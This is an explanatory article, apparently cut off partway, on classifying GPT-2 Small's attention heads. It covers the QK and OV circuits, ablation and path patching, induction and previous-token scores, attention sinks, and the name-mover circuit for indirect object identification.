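# Classifying the attention heads of GPT-2 Small and working out what each one computes

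## GPT-2 Small, its attention heads and how they are measured

GPT-2 Small is a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. It takes English text and gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its 144 attention heads do part of this computation by carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who use a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithms it runs, have given many of these heads names such as "previous-token head", "induction head" and "name mover head". Each name is a claim about what the head does. These claims rest on different kinds of measurement, and researchers disagree over whether most heads have a single function that can be named.

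### The model

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model of 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld that model because it feared misuse, and released a much smaller version, GPT-2 Small, "for researchers to experiment with". OpenAI first miscounted the smaller model's parameters as 117 million. Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*, gives the correct figure of 124 million, along with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens.

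The model turns each input token into a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one learned vector for the token and another for its position. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Twelve layers then update the stream in order. Each layer has 12 attention heads running in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results back to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into 50,257 logits, one for each candidate next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

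Each layer has 12 heads, so each head works with vectors of 768/12 = 64 numbers. The 144 heads hold about 28 million of the model's weights and the MLPs hold about twice as many, so an account of some behaviour that mentions only heads may be incomplete. The usual notation counts from zero, so L10H7 is the eighth head of the eleventh layer. Some papers write 10.7 for the same head. One is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to finish a sentence.

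Researchers still study GPT-2 Small, despite its age and size, mostly for practical reasons. Anyone can download the weights, which Hugging Face hosts under the MIT licence. Removing each head in turn takes only 144 passes over a set of prompts. The weights never change, so anyone who repeats a measurement from 2022 should get the same answer. GPT-2 Small is also a real language model with all the usual parts, whereas Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out much of the mathematics of heads on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The model is still heavily used, with about 10.1 million downloads in a month shown on its model card as of June 2026, though that figure doesn't measure the number of users.

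Wang and colleagues compare such work to the study of model organisms in biology, where studying one species closely leads to discoveries that hold for others. But findings from one model may not all hold for another. When they took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, they again found that only a few heads directly influenced the answer. The corresponding heads in GPT-2 Small attend to the names in the sentence, but not all of the heads in GPT-2 Medium did.

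### What one head computes

Take a prompt from the same study: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Consider one head at the final position, the word "to". Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current position $i$ and $x_j$ for the stream at any position $j$ up to and including it, in each case after a layer norm, a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies before every attention layer. Leaving out bias terms, the head uses three matrices to shrink these 768-number vectors to 64 numbers each:

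$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The vector $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $v_j$ the value. The match between query and key fixes how much attention position $j$ receives, and the value is the content that the head can move from there. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and applies a softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / 8)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / 8)}$$

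*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that the division keeps gradients from vanishing in the softmax. The numbers $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. A position whose scaled score is 1 higher than another's receives about 2.7 times as much attention. Because the numbers sum to one, a head must always attend to something. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to some default token when no token matches, and that the value vector there is small, so a large attention weight can move almost no information.

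The head then averages the values with these weights and uses a fourth matrix to expand the result back to 768 numbers, which it adds to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Textbooks usually describe this last step as stacking the results of all 12 heads in a layer and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the 12 outputs. This equivalence makes it reasonable to study heads one at a time, since no head's output depends on another head in the same layer.

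The same authors also regroup the four matrices into two pairs. Substituting the definitions into the formulas above gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK circuit, with $W_{QK}$ at its core, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, with $W_{OV}$ at its core, determines what the head writes for each position it attends to. Both matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, so a head can match on and move only a small part of what the residual stream contains.

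To show that the split is more than bookkeeping, Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. In the first run one records every attention pattern. In the second run one holds the patterns at their recorded values, and each head becomes a plain linear map from the stream at earlier positions to its output. All of the head's nonlinearity lies in the choice of where to attend. (In their attention-only toys the logits as a whole become linear in the tokens. In GPT-2 Small they do not, because of the MLPs and layer norms.)

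A head's behaviour depends on earlier layers as well as its own weights. The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ contain whatever those layers have added, so an earlier head can alter a later head's queries, keys or values. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, typically get their keys this way from a head in an earlier layer.

### The direct effect on a logit

The stream at the last position is a running sum, so each head's output is still one term of it when the model computes the logits. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$, the 768 numbers whose dot product with the final stream gives that token's logit. The direct effect of a head on the logit of $t$ is the projection of its output on that vector, $u_t \cdot h_i$. On the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" it is

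$$(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot h_i$$

A final layer norm between the residual stream and the unembedding complicates this. It subtracts the mean of the stream's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and offset to each. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so a head's raw projection is not in units of logits, and the same head output changes the logits less when the rest of the stream is large. One remedy is to hold the divisor fixed at its value from the actual run, which makes each logit an exact sum of the components' contributions plus a constant. Wang and colleagues left the layer norm out of their projections. They also tried approximations that included it, but these were complicated and gave similar correlations.

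In an invented example, a head at the word "to" places 0.6 of its attention on "Mary", a total of 0.1 on the two occurrences of "John", and 0.3 on other tokens. Its OV circuit adds 5 to a name's logit per unit of attention on that name, and attention on other tokens affects neither name's logit. The head then adds 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the logit of "John". Its direct effect on the logit difference is 2.5, which multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 12.

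If the OV circuit had the opposite sign, the head would write −5 logits per unit of attention. Its attention pattern would not change, but it would lower the logit difference by 2.5. GPT-2 Small has heads of both kinds, which attend to the same names but push their logits in opposite directions.

### Removing and replacing a head's output

A direct effect counts only what goes straight from the head to the logits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the whole model's logit difference on this prompt is 3.5. Subtracting the head's 2.5 suggests that 1.0 would remain without it. But an experimenter who removes the head might measure 3.0, because later heads respond to its absence (self-repair), or less than 1.0, because later heads needed its output. Measuring the effect of removing the head requires intervening on the running model, and four kinds of intervention are in common use.

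| Intervention | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the head's output to zero | How does the model perform with nothing at all from this head? |
| Mean ablation | Sets the output to its average over a reference set of prompts | How much depends on the part of the output that varies within that set? |
| Activation patching | Sets the output to its value on one other prompt and recomputes everything downstream | Does this head carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts? |
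| Path patching | Does the same, but only along chosen paths to chosen later components | Through which connection does the head have its effect? |

Zero ablation is the oldest ablation method for attention heads. Kadem and Zheng credit it to Michel, Levy and Neubig, who in 2019 tested the heads of BERT, a different model that also has 144 heads. Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every prompt, later components may rely on that vector as a constant, and deleting it then does damage that has little to do with the behaviour under study. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and switched to mean ablation.

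The reference set used to compute a mean determines which information the ablation removes, so an ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing the set. Suppose a head's output carries two facts, that a name should come next and that the name is "Mary". Averaging over many sentences with different names keeps the first fact and blurs the second. Wang and colleagues also wanted to remove the fact that one of the names occurs twice. All their test sentences share this fact, so averaging over them would have preserved it. They therefore averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, because the same token position can be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

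Activation patching needs a pair of prompts instead. For example, one can run the sentence about Mary and John, run it again with "Anna" in place of "Mary", and insert a head's output from the Anna run into the Mary run. If the model's prediction then shifts towards "Anna", the head's output carries the identity of the name. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, distinguish patching from ablation on the grounds that patching leaves the component in place and changes its value. Everything downstream responds to the new value, so patching measures a total effect, which is the direct effect plus whatever passes through later components.

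Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced under that name, separates these routes. They call the head under test the sender and the later component the receiver, which can be the queries, keys or values of other heads, or the end of the residual stream. The procedure runs the model four times:

1. Run the original prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the altered prompt and store all activations.
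3. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its stored value, except the sender, which takes its value from the altered prompt. Record what would arrive at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head, but not routes through MLPs, which the method recomputes. So when Wang and colleagues report a head's "direct" effect on the logits from path patching, the number includes the head's effect through the MLPs in between. The projection on an unembedding vector leaves that effect out, so the two figures can differ. If patching a head lowers the logit difference, the head was supporting the right answer.

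Researchers use these interventions to test whether a group of components forms a circuit. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and test it by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. In their circuit for choosing the right name, each node is a head at a particular token position, so a head can belong to the circuit at one position but not at another. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes another usage, in which the nodes are features, directions in the model's internal space that ideally each represent one recognisable thing. In that usage, a head is part of the computation between nodes and may not need its own name.

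### Grounds for naming a head, and a doubt about the unit

Researchers name heads based on four kinds of evidence. The easiest to collect is the head's attention pattern on some text. For example, a head that always attends one token back is called a previous-token head. The second is the head's causal role in a task, which researchers measure using prompts with a known right answer and the interventions just described. The third comes from the head's weights and needs no prompts. Researchers multiply out the QK and OV matrices to see which tokens match and which logits rise. The fourth is the head's behaviour over a large sample of ordinary text, which researchers use to check how much of that behaviour a single description covers.

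No one kind of evidence can replace the others. Tests of attention would not detect the reversed sign in the invented head, but a test of the head's effect would. Kadem and Zheng seem right to treat attention patterns as a source of hypotheses and to ask for interventions before anyone makes a causal claim. But an intervention on sentences about Mary and John only measures what a head does in such sentences, which are rare in the web text GPT-2 Small was trained on.

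All four approaches assume that the single head is the right unit to classify, but the mathematics gives some reason to doubt this. When a later head moves information that an earlier head has already moved, the pair acts as a unit that Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 9,504 possible pairs of heads in different layers. Virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer toy model that Elhage and colleagues examined, but they speculated that larger models would use them more.

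They also noted that an ordinary head has more capacity than it needs to move many of the things a language model must track. A head has 64 dimensions, but whether a passage is in the first or third person is very little information. One head could use the spare capacity for several unrelated jobs, which would make it polysemantic, and a test built around one of those jobs would not detect the others.

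## Sorting heads by where they attend

Running GPT-2 Small once on a text produces the attention patterns of all 144 heads, without the researcher having to define a right answer or ablate anything. Each pattern is a table of the weights $A_{ij}$, so a researcher can score every head on a description such as "attends to the previous token" by averaging the relevant entries, then rank the heads by score. The same few kinds of head also appear in many other language models, which suggests that they aren't just quirks of GPT-2 Small.

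### Parts of speech, grammar and distance

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, surveyed the heads of GPT-2 Small in the year OpenAI released it. They ran the model over 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of the training data, and summarised each head with averages of the form

$$\frac{\sum A_{ij}\, f(i,j)}{\sum A_{ij}}$$

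where the sums run over all sentences and all pairs of positions with $j \le i$. If $f$ is 1 when token $j$ is a noun and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of the head's attention that goes to nouns. If $f$ is 1 when tokens $i$ and $j$ stand in a grammatical dependency, as a verb and its subject do, the average is the head's "dependency alignment". If $f$ is the distance $i - j$, the average is the number of tokens that the head's attention typically spans.

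Many heads attend disproportionately to one part of speech. L9H0 gives nouns 43% of its attention, compared with a mean of 21% across all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, Vig and Belinkov found at least one head that gives it more than double the mean share of attention. The five heads that focus most on determiners (words such as "the") are all in the first four layers, and the five that focus most on proper nouns are all in the last three. Attention also reaches furthest in the deepest layers, although the distance varies widely among heads in the same layer.

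A head can score highly on dependency alignment without responding to grammar. Alignment is strongest in the middle layers, and L4H11 has the highest score of any head, 0.42, but it attends to the previous token whatever the words are. Vig and Belinkov also measured how much each head's pattern varies from sentence to sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L4H11 had the lowest value in the model, 0.004. Neighbouring tokens in the corpus are linked by a dependency 42% of the time, so always attending to the previous token is enough to produce the head's alignment score.

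L5H1's attention spans 14.2 tokens on average, the most of any head, in sentences that average 27.7 tokens. Heads with such long spans usually spread their attention thinly, but L5H1 concentrates it on a few words. Vig and Belinkov found that these words belong to repeated phrases, whose occurrences are often far apart.

Vig and Belinkov searched 100,000 sentences for the ones in which each head gave its largest single attention weight. L10H10 attends from an acronym to the phrase it abbreviates, L11H2 from a comma to the place name before it, and L11H10 from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun. These descriptions are based only on each head's most extreme cases, and they reported that most heads captured several types of pattern. Wang and colleagues later gave all three heads quite different labels, based on how each head affects the model's choice of a person's name.

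### Three scores and a random sequence

Researchers now use standard scores to find heads like L4H11 and L5H1. To measure attention to repeated text, they usually give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. Ordinary sentences work poorly for this because repeats are rare and a head could attend to the right word for reasons of grammar or meaning.

Let the sequence have $n$ random tokens, so that the two copies fill positions 1 to $2n$. The scores are

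$$\text{previous-token} = \frac{1}{2n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

$$\text{duplicate-token} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n}$$

$$\text{induction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

The previous-token score averages the attention from each token to the one before it. The duplicate-token score averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the same token in the first. The induction score averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the token just after its earlier occurrence.

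With 50 random tokens repeated once, position 60 holds the same token as position 10. A perfect previous-token head at position 60 attends to position 59, and a perfect duplicate-token head attends to position 10. A perfect induction head attends to position 11, which holds the token that followed last time and will come next, at position 61. From position 51 to position 100, its target is always 49 places back. A perfect head scores 1 on its own test. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would have an induction score of only about 0.014, so a score of 0.9 can't be an accident.

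The details of the test vary between studies. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a version that uses 50 random tokens repeated four times, excludes the 4% most common and 4% least common tokens, and averages over five sequences. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies nearly the same test to SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech.

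Random tokens rule out the other explanations for a high score. In a text that repeats "New York", a head might attend from "New" to "York" because the two words often go together in English. A random sequence has no such statistics. Elhage and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest test for an induction head, and the heads they had identified in a two-layer toy model passed it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the same reason for using such unnatural prompts. However, a high score shows what a head can do on random tokens, not how often it does this in ordinary text. The test also can't distinguish a head that needs one matching token from a head that needs a long matching prefix, because at position 60 the nine tokens before the current one match as well.

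The induction score also covers only half of the usual definition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties on a repeated random sequence: prefix matching, which the score measures, and copying, which means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* argues for using prefix matching alone, because many less relevant heads also copy, whereas high prefix-matching scores are specific to induction heads. This is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but the shortlist can include a head that attends to the right token and lowers its logit.

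### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose token A appears at positions 10 and 60, and token B appears at position 11. The token at position 60 matches the one at position 10, but the head attends to the B that follows it. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a pair of heads in different layers does this in their toy model.

1. At position 11, a previous-token head attends to position 10 and writes information about A into the residual stream. The stream at position 11 now contains both B and the fact that A came before it.
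2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key at position 11 from that added information. The key represents A, although the token there is B.
3. At position 60 the induction head computes its query from the current token, which is A.
4. The query matches the key at position 11, so the head attends there.
5. The head's OV circuit copies the token it finds at position 11, which is B, and so raises the logit of B as the next token.

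The matrices from the previous section express the same steps. Suppose the previous-token head puts all its attention on the preceding token. Leaving out layer norms, it adds $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_{10}$ to the stream at position 11, and the match between the induction head's query at 60 and its key at 11 then includes the term

$$x_{60}^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{10}$$

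Positions 10 and 60 hold the same token, so this term is large when the product of the two matrices matches each token with itself. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head alters the later head's keys. If there is no earlier A, no key matches, so the induction head attends to the first token and writes almost nothing.

The mechanism explains why the previous-token head matters even though its attention pattern looks trivial on its own. It also implies that a standard model needs at least two layers to have induction heads. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and found induction heads in all the standard models with more than one layer. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that in Llama-3-8B, a much newer model from Meta, about 3%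 of heads score 0.3 or more and some reach 0.98. The survey by Zheng and colleagues lists previous-token and duplicate-token heads among the types described in large language models.

GPT-2 may also build induction heads in a second way. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism, which starts with an earlier head that attends to previous copies of the current token, as a duplicate-token head does. At position 60, this head attends to position 10 and copies its position vector into the residual stream. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one and matches position 11. The earlier head therefore changes the induction head's query instead of its key. This works only in models that add position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does and the 34 models in the study do not. Both mechanisms put the attention on the same token, so the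 induction score can't be used to distinguish them.

### The top-scoring heads in GPT-2 Small

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) published a set of these scores for GPT-2 Small in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. The paper is mainly about a way to compare the weights of two heads, and they needed labelled heads to test it. For each sequence, they drew 100 random tokens from roughly the first 20,000 in the vocabulary, which tend to be the more common ones, and repeated them once. They then averaged each head's scores over 128 such sequences. Their labels are below, with the heads in order of score.

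| Label | Heads and scores |
|---|---|
| Previous-token (10) | L4H11 0.988, L3H7 0.533, L6H8 0.490, L2H2 0.485, L5H6 0.422, L3H2 0.408, L2H9 0.362, L3H8 0.344, L2H5 0.339, L3H6 0.330 |
| Induction (6) | L5H1 0.936, L5H5 0.927, L6H9 0.925, L7H10 0.914, L7H2 0.849, L5H0 0.425 |
| Duplicate-token (3) | L0H5 0.703, L3H0 0.660, L0H1 0.133 |

The two heads that stood out in 2019 come first on their respective lists. Vig and Belinkov used Wikipedia sentences and had no theory of induction heads, so the agreement is good evidence that the scores measure a stable property of these heads. The layers also fit the two-head mechanism. Most of the previous-token heads are in layers 2 to 4, and the induction heads are in layers 5 to 7. (L6H8 comes too late to supply keys to any induction head in layers 5 or 6.)

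The scores are better evidence about the model than the lengths of the lists, which depend partly on the cutoff. Yamagiwa and colleagues started with the labels from Wang and colleagues' study of names. They then took the ten highest-scoring heads on each of the previous-token and induction tests and gave the matching label to any that had none. Three of the top ten previous-token heads already had that label and the other seven had no label, so the list has exactly ten members, and a cutoff of twenty could have doubled its length.

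The induction list has six members because four of the ten top scorers already had other labels. L9H6 and L9H9 were labeled name mover heads, which attend to a name in the context and raise its logit, and L10H1 and L10H7 had related labels. L9H9 has a higher induction score (0.458) than L5H0 (0.425), but only L5H0 counts as an induction head. L10H7 scores 0.367 and lowers the logits of the names it attends to. Yamagiwa and colleagues also dropped L5H8 and L5H9, which Wang and colleagues had called induction heads, because neither reached the top ten.

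They treated duplicate-token heads differently because only three heads score clearly above the rest, and the fourth scores 0.045. They kept L0H1 and L3H0 from the earlier labels and replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which has the highest score. The older study's plot had already shown a large score for L0H5 and a small one for L0H10.

A threshold of 0.5 would give different counts again, with two previous-token heads, five induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. The induction scores fall from 0.849 to 0.474 after the fifth head, so five is a natural place to stop. The previous-token scores fall from 0.988 to 0.533 after the first head and then decline slowly. Calling all ten heads previous-token heads hides the difference between L4H11, which plainly is one, and the other nine, which on average give the previous token between a third and about half of their attention.

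Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how much attention each head gives to the current token, averaged over the whole sequence. L0H5 scores 0.639 on this measure and 0.703 on the duplicate-token test. Because the attention weights at each position sum to one, L0H5 can give the current token at most 0.297 on average in the second copy. Its overall average of 0.639 therefore requires an average of at least 0.98 in the first copy, where almost no token has an earlier duplicate. L0H5 seems to attend to any copy of the current token, including the current token itself, so the name "duplicate-token head" describes its behavior only when a token repeats.

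### Attention on the first token

All of these measurements must account for the large amount of attention that goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Vig and Belinkov found that the first token received 57% of attention on average in GPT-2 Small, and over 97% in some heads. They interpreted this attention as a default for when a head has nothing relevant to attend to, and excluded it from their other figures. Researchers now call the first token an attention sink.

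Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the model produces this sink. Their explanation depends on the bias terms that the simplified formulas in the previous section left out. GPT-2 adds a learned vector $b_Q$ to each head's query, so the match between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j$$

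The second term doesn't depend on $i$, so if $b_Q \cdot k_j$ is large for some position $j$, the head favours $j$ regardless of what the current token is or where it is in the text.

In most heads beyond the early layers, this term is much larger for the first position than for any other. This is because the first layer's MLP transforms the vector that marks position 1 into one with extreme values in three of its 768 coordinates, and the key weights of later heads, combined with $b_Q$, respond most strongly to those coordinates.

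Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to position 1, averaged over the heads in layers 3 to 10 (counting from zero), and then altered the model.

| Change to the model | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
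| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |

Erasing the first token's identity has almost no effect, but changing its position vector almost eliminates the sink. This is strong evidence that GPT-2's heads attend to the first token because of its position. The explanation is incomplete, since almost half of the effect remains when the query biases are zero, and Ran-Milo and colleagues accept that other components contribute. It also does not carry over directly to other models, many of which have sinks but lack one or more of these parts.

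The sink complicates attention scores whether or not a researcher counts it. If the researcher excludes it, as Vig and Belinkov did, the percentages can describe a small fraction of a head's attention. A head that gave 97% of its attention to the first token and 43% of the rest to nouns would give nouns about 1.3% of the total. If the researcher includes it, a head that is always partly active can have the same average score as one that is sometimes fully active. L5H0's induction score of 0.425 could mean that it gives the right token 42.5% of its attention at every position, or that it attends fully to the right token at 42.5% of positions and to the first token everywhere else. In the second case, it would be a precise induction head for a limited set of tokens. Determining which case applies requires looking at individual positions.

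Attention to the sink alone can produce a small duplicate-token score, because the target at the first position of the second copy is the first token. On the test with 100 random tokens, a head that attended only to the first token would score 0.01, slightly more than the 0.007 of a head that spread its attention evenly. The tenth-highest duplicate-token score is only 0.023, so the lower ranks of that list mean little.

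More seriously, a head can look idle because the test text gives it nothing to respond to. An induction head does little on text without repeats, and a head that responds to acronyms has nothing to match in random tokens. The three lists above cover 19 of the 144 heads. The tests also measured the other 125, but a low score on all three shows only that a head doesn't behave in these three ways on random tokens.

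Elhage and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the position it falls on. The weighted pattern shows how large a vector the head moves from each position, so most of the attention on the first token drops out. The three standard scores use the unweighted pattern. The correction matters less for a head such as L4H11, which gives nearly all its attention to the previous token and therefore little to the first. It matters more for heads with middling scores, where the first token may receive much of the attention that the score doesn't count.

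## Sorting heads by their part in one task

An attention score doesn't show whether the model uses the information a head moves, so the causal approach names a head for what it contributes to some behaviour. Wang and colleagues used this approach to study how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, and sorted 26 heads into seven classes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, called the resulting circuit the most studied in any language model, though their own tests of it gave much less steady results than the original tests.

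### The task and its control

The task is indirect object identification. In the example used so far, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the last clause and Mary, the right answer, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates for this task and filled them with random places, objects and names from a list of 100 English first names. The two names could appear in either order. Every word they inserted was a single token, so that positions lined up across sentences.

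The researchers chose the task partly because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The model might have solved the task another way, but the procedure gave them something definite to look for.

Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The model gave it an average probability of only 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names.

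The near-perfect baseline depends somewhat on the wording. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) found that GPT-2 Small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 97.7% of sentences from eight canonical templates, but in only 86.7% from eight new ones. The figure was 57.8% on the worst new template, not far above chance.

The control prompts are the three-name sentences described earlier, such as "When Paul and Lucy went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no right answer. Wang and colleagues used these sentences for mean ablation and as the altered prompts in path patching. In path patching, replacing a head's output with its output on a control prompt removes any information it carried about which name occurred twice.

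### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues found it easiest to work backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads to the logits at the final word, "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads push the output towards the right name. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised the difference, so these heads push the output away from the right name.

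The label "name mover" means that a head attends to a name and copies it, which a large effect alone doesn't show. From the final "to", the three supporting heads give the right name 0.59 of their attention on average. To test for copying, Wang and colleagues used 500 sentences to compare the attention a head gave to a name with the projection of the head's output on that name's unembedding vector. The correlation was above 0.81, so the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit.

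They then tested whether the heads copy names in general, using what they called a copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first layer's MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it attended to that name alone.
3. Apply the final layer norm and the unembedding, and check whether the name is among the five highest of the 50,257 logits.

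The copy score is the percentage of the 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The score leaves out the attention pattern, so a head could score highly without ever attending to a name in practice. Together, the copy score and the 0.59 attention figure cover both parts of the label, attending to names and copying them. Among the other classes, only the negative name movers have evidence this direct.

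L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to names. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on them with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. The two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so they reliably lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. This is why they are called "negative name movers". Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads hedge the model's predictions so that its loss is lower when it is confidently wrong. Later work on ordinary text described L10H7's function more broadly as copy suppression.

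Both kinds of head also appear in GPT-2 Medium. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in that model and found one active negative head, L19H1. This head seemed to lower the logit of the repeated name in particular, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 Small attend to all the names.

### The heads that steer the name movers

To be useful for this task, a name mover has to attend to "Mary" rather than "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for the source of that preference. They had reason to expect it in the query. The name movers' values seemed only to copy names. Their keys at "Mary" couldn't contain much about the task, because GPT-2's heads can't attend to later positions, and the second "John" comes after "Mary". The query is computed at the final "to", where the model can use information from the whole sentence.

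Patching the path from each head to the name movers' queries significantly reduced the logit difference for four heads: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. When all four were patched together, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four are called "S-inhibition heads" because they reduce the attention that name movers give to the subject's name (S). Their own attention pattern, which puts an average of 0.51 on the second "John", would not suggest this effect on other heads.

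The four S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways. They could write the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the name in second place"). Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. Both signals point to the same word in normal sentences, so the researchers built sentences in which they don't, ran the model on them, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs into runs on the original sentence.

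For instance, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name as the original, but its first occurrence is now in the other slot. The token signal stays correct and the position signal is inverted. If every name is swapped for a random one and the order stays the same, the position signal stays correct and the token signal carries no useful information. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both. Combining such changes gave six conditions, with these logit differences between "Mary" and "John":

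| Token signal | Position signal as in the original | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the token signal alone halves the logit difference, and inverting the position signal alone gives the wrong name the higher logit. Inverting both gives "John" almost as large a lead as "Mary" had originally, because the name movers now attend to the first "John" and copy it.

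Wang and colleagues summarised the table with the formula

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. With the original position signal and a random name, the formula gives 2.31, and the measured value is 2.45. All six measured values are slightly higher than the formula's, by about 0.3 on average. One possible reason is that a little of the information about the right name bypasses these four heads.

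Wang and colleagues suspected that the position signal mostly encodes the position of the two occurrences of "John" relative to each other, rather than their absolute positions in the text. When they patched in outputs from sentences with extra words at the start, which moved both occurrences by the same amount, the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They had no complete account of either signal.

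### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but write information about where the first one is. Some earlier head must therefore have put that information at the second "John". Wang and colleagues patched paths to the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values, and found that patching the values had the largest effect and patching the queries had none.

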